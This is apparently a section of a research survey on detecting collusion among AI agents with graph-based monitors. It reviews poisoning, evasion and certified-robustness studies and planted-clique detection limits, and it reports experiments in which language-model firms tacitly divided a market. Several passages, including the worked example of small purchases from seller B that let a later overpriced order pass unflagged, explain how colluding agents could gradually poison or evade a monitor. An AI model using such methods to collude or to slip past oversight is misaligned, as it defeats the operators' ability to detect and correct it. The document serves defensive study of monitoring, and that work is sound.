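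With a 30% budget, LoReTTA lowered MRR by an average of 29.47% on the same four models and the same datasets, except that emails from the company Enron replaced the Bitcoin ratings. The loss ranged from 15.6% on Enron to 42.0% on MOOC, where two of the four models ran out of memory and produced no result. Pal and colleagues describe the figures for individual datasets as maximums, yet these figures average exactly 29.47%, so the reported average may be an average of maximums and the typical loss may be smaller. The budget is also unclear, because it is supposed to cover removals and additions together, but the method appears to use all of it on removals and then add the same number of edges.

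The T-SHIELD filter made TGN perform much worse under the LoReTTA attack. Versions of LoReTTA that had access to between 20% and 80% of the training data left TGN's MRR on Wikipedia at 57% to 67%. When Pal and colleagues added T-SHIELD, MRR fell to about 10%. Only about 30% of the edges the filter removed had been added by the attack. If LoReTTA had replaced 30% of the training edges, removing edges at random would have been equally precise. The filter may have needed different thresholds for this attack, but an operator who does not know which attack to expect would have the same difficulty choosing them.

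Pal and colleagues also ran four anomaly detectors for streams of edges and concluded that LoReTTA is practically undetectable, because no detector exceeded 70% in both precision and recall. That standard is too strict for a monitor whose alarms lead to an investigation. On the Wikipedia dataset, one detector, F-FADE, caught between 15% and 30% of the edges the attack added, with no false alarms. On UCI, another detector caught 84% of the edges added by one version of the attack, and 65% of its alarms were correct. Precision would be lower if added edges were rarer, but these results are good enough to show that someone is tampering with the data.

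*Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the High Impact Attack, the most damaging of the poisoning attacks. The attacker sees the complete training history, trains a substitute model, and adds and deletes edges around nodes that are gaining contacts quickly or that connect separate communities. With a 30% budget, the attack reduced mean reciprocal rank (MRR) by an average of 35.55% across five datasets and four models, compared with 23.70% for T-SPEAR in the same tests. Jeon and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound because real attackers may know only part of the history.

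One side experiment tested additions alone, which is closer to what agents could do, since they can add interactions but usually cannot delete other agents' records. On Wikipedia, the full attack reduced TGN's MRR from 80.5% to 46.3%. Additions alone reduced it to 52.5%, so most of the damage did not require deletions.

### Misleading a finished model

Evasion attacks change the recent history that a trained model uses to make predictions. The first two studies below used models that take a series of graph snapshots as input instead of a continuous stream of events.

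*Reinforcement Learning-based Black-Box Evasion Attacks to Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which a program learns by trial and error which edges to add and delete. The program could query the target model, DyGCN, for predictions but did not know how it worked, and could change 2% of the edges in each snapshot. DyGCN's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 12.4% and 16.7% on two networks of contacts between people, and by 45.5% on a network linking voles caught in the same traps. All three networks were small, with 113 to about 1,500 nodes.

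Li, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, argue that the 2020 attack is impractical because it needs millions of queries. They allowed at most 5,000 queries and 1,000 changes, and tested three models on three networks of up to 6,474 nodes. Under these limits, the 2020 attack did less damage than random changes in six of nine tests. Their own attack, which shares what it learns across several targets, lowered F1 by 0.9% to 24.0%. A query limit that protects a model against one attack may therefore fail against a more efficient one.

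Both attacks use the difference between the model's predictions and what happened next as feedback. Colluding agents know their own plans but not what everyone else will do, so they would have to wait for this feedback or rely on past data. Keeping the monitor's scores private would deprive them of much of this feedback.

*MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sees the graph only up to the moment of the attack and can add nodes and edges but not remove any. Here, the effects of earlier attacks faded as new events changed the nodes' memories. The MemFreezing attack pushes small groups of connected nodes into a state in which their memories hardly respond to new events. The nodes' similar memories reinforce one another, and the effect can spread to nodes that join later. Dai and colleagues report that the attack lowered accuracy for longer than earlier attacks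 did, even when the model had defences.

This attack comes closest to what a group of agents could do, although its main version requires knowing the model's parameters. If the monitor's memories of colluding agents stopped updating, it would score their new behaviour against an outdated history, and might miss a change or raise alarms about harmless changes.

| Study | Type | What the attacker sees | Budget | Models / datasets | Loss of accuracy |
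|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Poisoning | All the data | 30% of edges | 4 / 4 | 18.9% of MRR on average |
| Pal and colleagues | Poisoning | Training data | 30% of edges | 4 / 4 | 29.47% of MRR on average |
| Jeon and colleagues | Poisoning | Training data | 30% of edges | 4 / 5 | 35.55% of MRR on average |
| Fan and colleagues | Evasion | Past graphs and the model's predictions | 2% of edges per snapshot | 1 / 3 | 12.4% to 45.5% of F1 |
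| Li and colleagues | Evasion | Past graphs and predictions from up to 5,000 queries | Up to 1,000 changes | 3 / 3 | 0.9% to 24.0% of F1 |

### Retraining on the colluders' own traffic

Poisoning matters for an agent monitor because the agents it watches write part of its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes the same weakness in factories and utilities, where operators periodically retrain detectors on new sensor readings. An attacker who can influence the readings can gradually alter them so that the retrained detector classifies a later attack as normal. An attacker who doesn't know when retraining happens has to repeat the false readings.

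For example, a purchasing agent makes 100 purchases a week, and its monitor retrains every week on the last ten weeks, or 1,000 purchases. This simplified monitor flags a purchase if the seller received less than 2% of the agent's purchases in that window. The agent has bought from seller B only once, so a large, overpriced order from B would raise an alarm. Suppose the agent first makes five of its weekly purchases from B, all of them small. Ignoring the one earlier purchase once these begin, B's share changes as follows:

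| Weeks of small purchases | B's share of the window | Surprise, $-\log(\text{share})$ | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.9 | Yes |
| 2 | 1% | 4.6 | Yes |
| 4 | 2% | 3.9 | No |
| 10 | 5% | 3.0 | No |

The first 20 small purchases all raise alarms, but a reviewer would find only cheap, genuine purchases. From the fifth week, the large order raises no alarm either, unless the monitor also checks prices. A real TGN also learns from similar agents instead of simply counting purchases, so the pairing could be treated as normal sooner or later than in this example.

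Those 20 purchases are 2% of the agent's own window but only 0.002% of the data on a platform with a million purchases. The 30% budgets in the studies above are therefore a poor guide to what colluders need. Those attacks try to lower accuracy across the whole graph, while colluders need the monitor to accept only a few pairings, and they generate their own part of the recorded history. Outside graph models, *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data could plant hidden weaknesses in detectors that classify network connections. The detectors still worked almost normally on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have revealed the problem.

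Gradual poisoning works better against some detectors than others. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), an attacker had to overwrite between 0 and 35% of the 250 initial training points to get 20 kinds of network attack past a simple detector. But in *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that a detector trained on data from a physical system resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in a standard dataset. Their poisoning methods worked only for a few types and sizes of attack. Physical systems may be harder to poison because readings from different sensors have to agree. No similar constraint prevents an agent from buying from a new seller.

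An operator could stop retraining, but the monitor would then raise more false alarms as normal behaviour changed. *METANOIA* (2025) identifies this problem in intrusion detectors that use provenance graphs, and warns that simply continuing to train them on new data weakens detection. Some newer detectors adapt even faster. The one in *Online Test-Time Adaptation for Generalizable Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) scores each batch of live traffic and then uses it to update its patterns of normal and anomalous behaviour. To make the updates more reliable, it checks how certain its predictions are and whether neighbouring edges support them. Colluders could probably provide that support for one another.

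The operator could also leave flagged interactions out of the training data. In the example, B's share would then never rise, and the large order would still raise an alarm. But an honest new supplier would raise alarms forever too, unless a reviewer could approve it. With a TGN, the operator would also have to keep flagged interactions out of the memories, which change without retraining.

The operator could also keep an older version of the monitor and review interactions that the new version accepts but the old one flags. In a related approach, Spelter and colleagues compare a detector with a simplified baseline model to look for signs of poisoning. In the example, a version from ten weeks earlier would still flag the large order. Colluders could wait until that version was replaced too, but they would have to keep up the small purchases for longer.

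### From predicting links to detecting collusion

A loss of MRR means that the model scores genuine interactions lower relative to random ones, so a monitor might raise more false alarms. It does not directly show that the monitor would miss more collusion. In the first section's example, 95 of 1,094 alarms were correct. If an attack tripled the false alarms from 999 to 2,997 without hiding any colluders, only about 3% of the alarms would be correct. The extra false alarms could help colluders by exhausting the reviewers, but none of the poisoning studies measured this effect.

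The attackers in these studies also have powers that agents lack. T-SPEAR can add an edge between almost any two recently active nodes, but a colluding ring can't make two outsiders trade with each other. If a ring controls 100 of 10,000 agents, only about 2% of possible pairs include a member. The ring would therefore probably do much less damage to the model as a whole, but it could still add as many interactions among its own members as its resources allow.

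There is less work on the detectors themselves. *Learning Dynamic Graph Representations through Timespan View Contrasts* (2026) notes that anomaly detection on changing graphs has received relatively little attention. No 2026 study appears to attack a memory-based detector directly. Heijmans and colleagues come close by attacking a money-laundering detector instead of a link predictor, but that detector keeps no memory of each account.

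*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests attacks that AI agents could plausibly carry out. In one, compromised computers make harmless connections to other computers at random. In another, the attacker adds new nodes, which affected the detector only when there were more than 100. Training the detector on manipulated traffic made it substantially more robust, though not perfect. An owner of AI agents could easily create 100 copies, but this detector has no memory that the copies could poison.

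The most direct test of group detection used colluders that could not adapt. In *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026), a temporal model identified with 99% accuracy which simulated social networks contained a group of collaborating malicious users. Half of the networks contained such a group, which the researchers defined as a specific pattern of six edges formed within seven time steps, so a group that took eight steps to form the same pattern would have counted as normal.

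## Graph defences under informed attack, and what certificates guarantee

Tests against colluders that cannot adapt may make a weak detector look robust. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) measured how large this effect can be by designing a separate attack for each of seven well-known GNN defences. Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem with certificates, which prove that no attack within a stated budget can change a decision. Most of this work tests classifiers that sort scientific papers by topic in a citation network, where nodes are papers and edges are citations. None of it involves colluding agents, so applying it to them is an inference.

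### Seven defences, seven attacks

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by how they work and chose seven that covered most of the types, usually the most cited of each. They chose before running any experiments, so they could not pick the easiest targets. Developers usually test such defences by reusing an attack computed for an undefended GNN. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and adapted the attack to it.

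One of the seven, Jaccard-GCN, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks mostly added such edges. An attacker who knows this can add edges that pass the filter. The researchers needed about half an hour to build a first working attack.

The researchers spent three days on SVD-GCN, a defence that replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps only the main patterns of connection. Older attacks used many of their allowed changes on edges that the simplification removed, so the researchers estimated which new edges would survive it and added those. Links to nodes that already had many edges worked especially well. On the citation network Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges cut the defence's accuracy to below 24%. SVD-GCN's developers had found much less damage with their own adaptive attack, so a developer's adaptive test can also be too weak.

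Mujkanovic and colleagues gave each defence a robustness score that covers a range of attack budgets. On average, scores were 40% lower under the adapted attacks than under the reused ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GNN when the attacker targeted the whole test set, and most of the others roughly matched it. Two kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their developers had reported. The researchers had first tuned the defences to make them more robust, so the comparison was not biased against them.

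No single attack would have revealed all of this. When the researchers tried each attack on the other models, the attack designed for a model did the most damage to it in 15 of 16 cases. They published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but SVD-GCN would have partly passed that test without the graphs made to attack it. Replaying old attacks on newer intrusion detectors was misleading for the same reason.

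Colluding agents would have less power than these attackers. Three of the defences were especially vulnerable to deleted edges, and agents can rarely delete a recorded interaction. They are also unlikely to know a monitor's exact parameters. However, disguising a single node usually took fewer changes when it had fewer edges, so an agent with a short record would be easy to disguise.

### Later tests

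*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) later tested three of the seven defences against an existing attack that adds new nodes. With 50 new nodes in Citeseer, another citation network, the undefended GNN classified 62.9% of papers correctly and the three defended models between 61.1% and 61.8%. On Cora-ML, the undefended model scored 76.4% and the defended models between 74.5% and 77.1%. These small differences give an operator little reason to prefer the defended models. Similarly, the fraud detectors that Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim attacked often did worse than versions without a graph.

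A defence can also look robust because of how researchers split the data. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AuditVotes* that a model tested on nodes it saw during training can appear perfectly robust by memorising the original graph. Its robustness on new nodes would remain unknown, which matters for agent platforms because new accounts appear all the time.

### How votes produce a guarantee

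Most certificates for GNNs rely on voting. Suppose a monitor makes 60 separate judgements about an agent, each from a different version of the graph, and the majority decides. Let $n_a$ be the number of votes for the winning answer and $n_b$ the number for the other. Each vote that an attacker changes takes one from the winner and gives one to the other side, so it reduces the lead by two. After $r$ changed votes, the winner has at least $n_a - r$ and the other side at most $n_b + r$. If a tie counts against the winner, the decision is safe as long as

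$$n_a - r \;\geq\; n_b + r + 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \;\leq\; \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

For example, an agent gets 41 votes for "colluder" and 19 for "benign", and the operator's rule is that a tie clears the agent. The formula gives 21/2, rounded down to 10. After ten changed votes the result is 31 to 29 and the flag stands, but an eleventh makes it 30 to 30 and clears the agent. If the 41 votes had instead been for "benign", that decision would survive eleven changes, because a tie would still clear the agent.

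Changing just over half of the votes can overturn even a unanimous decision, so an operator who wants a larger guarantee needs more voters. The operator also has to ensure that each change to the graph affects only a few votes, and researchers have found two main ways to do this.

### Splitting the graph among the voters

Partition voting gives each voter a different part of the graph. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) assigns every edge to one of many subgraphs with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the names of the two nodes into a seemingly random number. The same GNN then classifies the agent in each subgraph. Adding or deleting an edge changes only one subgraph and therefore at most one vote, so the 41–19 vote to flag the agent would survive any ten edge changes.

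The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, the GNN and the entire graph. The operator of a certified monitor could therefore publish everything without weakening the guarantee, whereas Artemis relies on a secret filter. An attacker could still use the published information to plan an attack that exceeds the budget.

New accounts are a problem for this method because a new node with 30 edges could change 30 votes. Li and Wang's second version treats each edge as a pair of one-way links and puts all the links leaving a node into the same subgraph. Information in a GNN travels only along links, so a new node can influence other nodes in just one subgraph and counts as one change, no matter how many edges it has.

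AGNNCert protects a finished model, but its guarantee could be much weaker if someone had poisoned the training data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with PGNNCert, which trains a separate classifier on each subgraph and limits how many classifiers a change to the training data can affect. In the version designed for new nodes, however, one changed edge can affect two node classifiers, so a margin that covers 25 new nodes would cover only 12 changed edges.

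Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy at 200 changes for node classification, meaning that about 70% of test nodes are classified correctly and guaranteed to keep that classification. PGNNCert's guarantees reach at most 25 changes for nodes and 30 for whole graphs. These limits are half the default number of subgraphs that vote on each classification (50 and 60), so they reflect the number of voters rather than how much a real attacker can do.

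Defences with these guarantees are somewhat less accurate than an ordinary GNN when there is no attack. On a network of medical papers, AGNNCert was 81% to 82% accurate, compared with 86% for the ordinary GNN. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, it was 68% accurate instead of 72%, and testing took 107 seconds instead of 1.1. The defences also certify far fewer decisions as the attacker is allowed more changes. When PGNNCert classified graphs of proteins, its certified accuracy was 74% with no changes, 52% with five, 26% with ten and zero with fifteen.

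### A guarantee that ignores the graph

A classifier that ignores edges cannot be misled by changes to them. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that a certificate against edge changes is useful only if its certified accuracy exceeds such a classifier's accuracy. PGNNCert failed this test on every dataset they tried. On Cora-ML, an ordinary GNN scored 79% in their tests and a classifier without edges scored 74%, so a certified method has only five percentage points of room to improve on the classifier without edges.

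This happens because splitting a graph many ways leaves each part almost empty. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues found virtually no connections within the subgraphs once there were more than 50 of them. AGNNCert's large budgets probably have the same weakness. Certifying 200 changes requires at least 400 voters, and dividing Cora-ML's 8,416 edges among 400 subgraphs would leave about 21 edges in each to connect 2,995 papers. A paper with six edges would have a neighbour in at most six subgraphs. The other 394 votes would be made without its citations, so the decision would be hard to change mainly because it hardly depended on the graph.

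This is a serious problem for detecting collusion, because much of the evidence is in the edges. If ten agents have all dealt with one another, the graph has 45 edges between them, which form 120 triangles. If a hash function spreads those edges over 60 subgraphs, each subgraph gets less than one on average. The probability that all three edges of a triangle land in the same subgraph is 1 in 3,600, so there is about a 3% chance that any of the 120 triangles stays intact. Every voter would miss the group because no subgraph would contain enough evidence of it, and the certificate would guarantee the resulting wrong verdict.

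Gosch and colleagues try to fill the gaps with artificial edges. Their method, ST-GPA, trains a GNN on each subgraph, uses it to predict which nodes belong to the same class, and links those nodes. It then trains the final classifier on the subgraph with the added edges. Each subgraph's artificial edges come only from its own share of the data, so a changed edge in the original graph still affects only one vote. With this method, they could use 800 subgraphs, enough for a guarantee against up to 400 changes, and still do better than a classifier without edges.

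ST-GPA can also protect against wrong labels. A monitor that learns from reviewed alarms needs this protection because reviewers sometimes clear colluders by mistake. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, certified accuracy was 66.5% when an attacker could change 5% of the training labels, and 36.2% when it could change 10%. Protecting against wrong labels and changed edges together was much harder, and on the smaller datasets certified accuracy was almost zero against even one change.

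The artificial edges may not help much with collusion. They are guesses about which nodes are alike, so they cannot restore the links in a ring whose members look honest individually. The method began to help when at least 60% of edges linked nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. An agent platform could easily exceed both thresholds because most of its edges link honest agents to each other, even if its colluders, like the fake accounts on Renren, link almost entirely to honest users.

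ST-GPA's guarantee also assumes that the attacker cannot add nodes or change node features, so it doesn't cover Sybil accounts. Finding the artificial edges took too much computation to scale to a network of 169,343 papers, and an agent platform could be much larger.

Gosch and colleagues tested their 800-voter model against a real attack, reusing one designed for an ordinary GNN. The attack had little effect, which they suggest was partly because it was not adapted to their model. Nobody has yet worked out how to adapt an attack to so many separately trained classifiers. The certificate still holds within its budget, but the test is weak evidence of how the model would perform beyond that budget.

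### Voting on random copies

Randomised smoothing uses many randomly altered copies of the whole graph. The monitor might make 100,000 copies, delete different nodes and edges from each, run the same GNN on every copy, and count each output as a vote. An attacker's new node can influence a vote only if the node and a path from it to the target both survive the deletions.

Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, turn this into a condition much like the one for counted votes. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of votes for the two leading answers, and let $p(E)$ be the probability that information from any new node reaches the target in a random copy. The decision cannot change if

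$$p(E) < \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}$$

Suppose the monitor deletes each node with 90% probability and each edge with 80% probability in each copy of the graph. A new node linked directly to the target then reaches it in 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of copies. With ten such nodes, at least one reaches the target in at most $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of copies, ignoring longer routes. The decision is then safe if it leads the vote by more than 37 percentage points, as it would with a 70% to 30% split.

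Deleting nodes as well as edges leaves far more copies free of the attack. Suppose ten new nodes have five edges each. If the monitor deletes only edges, each with probability 0.8, all 50 disappear in 0.8⁵⁰ of the copies, or about one in 70,000. If it also deletes 90% of the nodes, about half of the copies contain none of the 50 edges. This is the main idea behind the method in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*. On Cora-ML, the method achieved 72.9% certified accuracy against ten new nodes added after training, while a version that deleted only edges achieved zero. Its ordinary accuracy was 73.5%, compared with about 82% for a GNN without smoothing.

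Its guarantees were weaker when the attacker added nodes before training. With one choice of settings, certified accuracy on Cora-ML was 53% for 10 new nodes, 13% for 40 and 2% for 50. But when Lai and colleagues attacked the model with 50 new nodes, it still classified 76% of papers correctly. The worst possible attack could leave accuracy anywhere between 2% and 76%, because the certificate may be too pessimistic or a stronger attack may exist.

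Smoothing gives a statistical guarantee, with 99% confidence in these tests, whereas partition voting gives a certain one. Smoothing can also be very slow, taking almost 17 hours to certify decisions on the network of medical papers in Li and Wang's tests, compared with 45 seconds for AGNNCert.

Some smoothing methods also add edges at random, which gives stronger protection against an attacker who adds edges. But real graphs have far more missing edges than existing ones. Cora-ML has about 4.5 million possible pairs of nodes, so adding each missing edge with a probability of 10% would create nearly 450,000 random edges, more than 50 for every real one. Accuracy can fall below 50% at that setting, according to *AuditVotes*.

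AuditVotes uses node features to remove implausible edges and restore plausible ones in each copy of the graph before the GNN votes. It also ignores votes in which the GNN has low confidence. Against an attacker who could add up to 20 edges, this raised certified accuracy on Citeseer from 14.7% to 72.6%. The guarantee covers changes to edges but not to features, which is a significant gap for AI agents because an agent's owner can rewrite its profile or change how it behaves.

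### Guarantees for a group of decisions

The certificates above cover each decision separately, so they allow for an attacker who chooses different new nodes for each target. A real attacker has to use the same nodes against all of them. Lai, Pan and their co-authors therefore calculate the largest number of decisions that a single attack could change. With 140 new nodes in a version of Citeseer with 2,110 papers, and at most four edges per new node, their method guaranteed that at least 81.2% of 100 target decisions would not change. Checking the same decisions one at a time guaranteed none of them. With 20 new nodes, the individual certificates did slightly better, guaranteeing all the decisions instead of 97%.

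The group certificate guarantees a minimum number of safe decisions but doesn't identify them. Suppose an operator has correctly flagged 100 agents, ten of which belong to one ring. If the certificate guarantees that at least 81 flags will survive, the other 19 might not, and they could include all ten of the ring's flags. A ring that wants to protect only its own members could concentrate its whole budget on those ten. The certificate is therefore more useful for limiting estimates of the overall damage to the monitor than for establishing whether a particular ring will still be caught.

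| Certificate | Changes covered | What counts as a change | Reported guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNNCert | After training | An edge, a node or a node's features | About 70% certified accuracy at 200 changes |
| PGNNCert | Before training | An edge, a node or a node's features | Up to 25 changes for nodes and 30 for whole graphs |
| Node-aware bi-smoothing | Before or after training | A new node with up to five edges | Ten new nodes: 55% certified accuracy before training and 73% after (best settings, Cora-ML) |
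| Collective certificate | After training | A new node with up to four edges | 140 new nodes: 81.2% of target decisions (Citeseer) |
| AuditVotes | After training | A new edge between existing nodes | 20 new edges: 73% certified accuracy (Citeseer) |
| ST-GPA | Before training | An edge or a label | Up to 400 edge changes with 800 subgraphs |

These guarantees differ from FRAUDAR's, which limits how many edges an undetected ring can have but does not keep any particular decision stable.

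### Stable verdicts, right or wrong

A certificate protects a decision whether or not it is correct. If a colluder receives 41 votes for "benign" and 19 for "colluder", the monitor clears it, and changing up to eleven edges cannot reverse that decision. Even if the operator later recovers eight missing log entries that link the agent to known colluders and reruns the monitor with those eight edges included, the monitor is guaranteed to clear the agent again. High certified accuracy on a test set makes such mistakes less common, but certified accuracy, like plain accuracy, is nearly useless when colluders are rare.

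The same stability protects honest agents from false accusations. On an open payment network, anyone can send money to an agent without its consent, so a ring could send small payments from several known bad accounts to a competitor's agent, hoping that a GNN would classify it as bad too. If the competitor had 50 benign votes out of 60, the ring would need to change at least 21 votes. Protecting honest agents may be the best use of certificates for agent monitors, because an operator could require a minimum margin before excluding an agent automatically.

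Margins could also help show whether camouflage already in the graph is why an agent was cleared. Suppose the monitor clears an agent with a margin that covers eleven edge changes. If the agent had added ten camouflage edges, removing them would not change the verdict, so the camouflage cannot be why the monitor cleared it. If the margin covered only two changes, the camouflage might be the reason. An operator could review agents cleared with small margins, although colluders could then add more camouflage to increase their margins.

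The operator can set the threshold below a simple majority. If it flags any agent with at least 20 of the 60 votes, a colluder with 41 would have to change 22 votes to escape, instead of 11. But an honest agent with five votes against it would stay unflagged through at most 14 changed votes, instead of 25. The lower threshold makes colluders harder to hide but honest agents easier to frame, and it would probably also increase false alarms.

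### Thirty changes and a busy platform

A budget of 25 to 30 edge changes is about twice the number of action edges an average agent has in MoltGraph, which contains about 13 per agent for a month on Moltbook. If a monitor's verdict on an average agent could survive any 25 edge changes, it would stay the same even if the agent deleted all 13 edges and added 12 different ones. Such a verdict cannot depend much on what the agent did that month.

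For a busy agent or a large ring, the same budget is small. The 53 agents that started OpenAI's July message board posted about 22 messages each in three hours. Thirty camouflage payments of ten cents would cost three dollars. PGNNCert's budget is also shared across all changes to the training data, so 100 colluders who each added one misleading edge would make more than three times the allowed number of changes. Thirty edges are about 0.02% of the action edges in MoltGraph, whereas the poisoning studies in the previous section let attackers change up to 30%.

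How the operator counts changes therefore matters as much as the size of the budget. A thousand payments between the same two agents affect only one vote if the operator assigns payments to subgraphs by the pair of accounts involved, but they could affect every vote if it assigns each payment separately. Assigning payments by pair makes the guarantee more useful, but a colluder can still spread its payments over many partners.

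Gosch and colleagues prove that partition voting works for any kind of object, provided that each object is assigned to a part without regard to the other objects. An operator could therefore treat all activity by one owner's agents as a single object. With 60 subgraphs, the guarantee might then cover up to 30 dishonest owners, even if each ran a thousand agents. The guarantee would depend on identifying owners correctly, which is difficult on both Moltbook and x402. Grouping by owner would also put colluders with different owners into different subgraphs, so no voter would receive both sides of their relationship.

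### Certificates and time

All of these certificates are for static graphs, and no published certificate appears to cover a temporal graph model. This gap matters because bursts of activity and gradual changes in behaviour are among the main signs of collusion. Certifying a model with memory is also harder, since one false event can affect how the model processes every later event.

Partition voting might extend to such models. An operator could divide the events among 60 models, each with its own memory. A false event could then corrupt one model's memory for months without affecting the other 59 votes. The operator would have to assign each event by something that other events cannot change, such as the names of the two agents involved. Sending every sixtieth event in the log to the same model would not work, because one extra event at the start would shift all the later ones to different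 models.

Splitting comments among models would make timing patterns easy to lose. If the operator assigned Moltbook comments by agent and post, all five comments in a burst would reach the same model only about once in 13 million cases. Assigning them by post would keep the burst together, and any number of false comments on one post would affect only one vote. But a ring that commented once on each of many posts could still affect many votes, and the evidence that its members repeatedly appeared on the same posts would be split among different models. Nobody appears to have tested whether a monitor built this way could detect collusion well enough to make its guarantee useful.

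## Collusion that leaves little or no trace in the graph

Certificates and better scoring methods don't help if the graph contains too little evidence of collusion. A colluding group may be so small or loosely linked that many similar groups arise by chance, or its members may coordinate without any contact that the graph could record as an edge. An operator then has to examine the results of the agents' actions, what they write, or their models' internal activity.

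### A clique hidden in a random graph

Theorists use the planted-clique problem to study the limits of finding hidden groups. For each pair of $n$ agents, a coin toss decides whether they are linked. Adding every missing link among $k$ chosen agents then makes them a clique. The task is to tell whether a graph contains such a clique, or to find its members.

Small cliques are impossible to find because a random graph already has so many. The expected number with $k$ members is

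$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}$$

MoltGraph has 11,874 agents. A random graph of that size would have about 4 × 10²⁰ cliques of ten, and nothing would distinguish a planted one from the rest. As graphs grow, the largest clique that arises by chance approaches $2\log_2 n$ members, and *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) explains that no procedure can identify a planted clique below that size. The formula gives 27 for 11,874 agents, but it is accurate only for very large graphs. In a random graph of MoltGraph's size, the expected number of cliques is about 430 for 21 members but only 0.1 for 22, so the limit here is closer to 22.

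Above this limit, an exhaustive search would work but could take far too long. The classic fast methods need a clique of about $\sqrt{n}$ members, or 109 here. The average agent has about 5,937 links, with a standard deviation of 54. A clique of 109 gives each member about 54 extra links, but roughly 1,900 other agents exceed the average by at least that much by chance. A fast method therefore has to combine weak evidence from many members.

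Recent work has lowered the number, but it still grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, reduced the smallest group that a fairly fast method can find from about $0.61\sqrt{n}$ to $0.33\sqrt{n}$, which would be 36 agents instead of 66. These results describe very large graphs, so an operator cannot simply apply the formulas to a platform of this size. For example, a slower version of the method reaches $0.08\sqrt{n}$, which would be about eight agents here, below the limit for any method.

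No known fast method finds a planted clique that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, according to *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026). Ghosal and colleagues are confident enough in the problem's difficulty to base an encryption scheme partly on it. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved a related assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis. That hypothesis had implied that finding cliques in the hardest graphs takes exponential time, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains. The planted-clique conjecture is a separate assumption about random graphs, and Ghosal and colleagues still relied on it in November.

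Many small groups are easier to detect together than one is alone. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026) conjectures that simply counting edges begins to reveal the presence of $t$ cliques of size $k$ when $tk^2$ reaches about $n$. With rings of ten, that would take about 119 rings, which would contain a tenth of all the agents. Even then the operator would learn only that the graph had too many edges, not which agents belonged to a ring.

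### Sparse networks and loose groups

Real networks of agents are much sparser than this, which makes tight groups easier to find. If the 11,874 agents had four random contacts each, chance would produce about 11 triangles and almost certainly no clique of four. The figures of 27 and 109 therefore do not apply. Ten colluders who had all dealt with one another would be obvious, but so would an honest team whose members had done the same.

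Loosely linked groups are harder to detect. The same sparse graph contains about 1.6 billion chains of ten agents, so a colluding group that passes its messages along a chain is hidden among them. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) finds that thick paths and cycles, in graphs whose links have noisy weights, can also be detectable in principle but not by fast methods.

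Some searches tolerate missing links. *Revisiting the Maximum Defective Clique Problem* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to find the largest group that lacks at most a set number of links. With an allowance of five, it could return a colluding group of ten agents that had dropped five of its 45 possible links. Ten agents linked only in a chain lack 36 of those links, and an allowance that large would also admit many innocent groups. No published result appears to give detection limits for a network with honest teams, popular sellers and a few colluders, so an operator would have to estimate them by adding artificial colluding groups to its own data.

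### Dividing a market without a message

Tacit collusion can leave no edges in the graph. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put two language-model firms in a repeated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Both firms can make two products, and each makes one of them more cheaply. They see past quantities, prices and profits and keep notes for themselves, but they cannot send messages and nobody tells them to coordinate. The researchers ran 90 markets with six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

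They measured collusion by how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm could gain by changing only its own output. By this measure, collusion was severe in 50% of the markets. Adding a written ban to the firms' instructions barely helped, with 44% still severe. Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions cut the share to 5.6%. (The "governance graph" behind these penalties is a diagram of rules, not an interaction graph.)

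Dividing a market is not the same as restricting output, however. The experiment builds on one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which the price was 100 minus half of total output, and a unit cost 40 or 50 to make. Their firms often settled near 80 units from the cheaper producer and 5 from the other. From these numbers we can calculate what buyers would pay:

| Outcome for each product | Cheaper firm's output | Other firm's output | Price | Each firm's total profit |
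|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Most profitable division | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |
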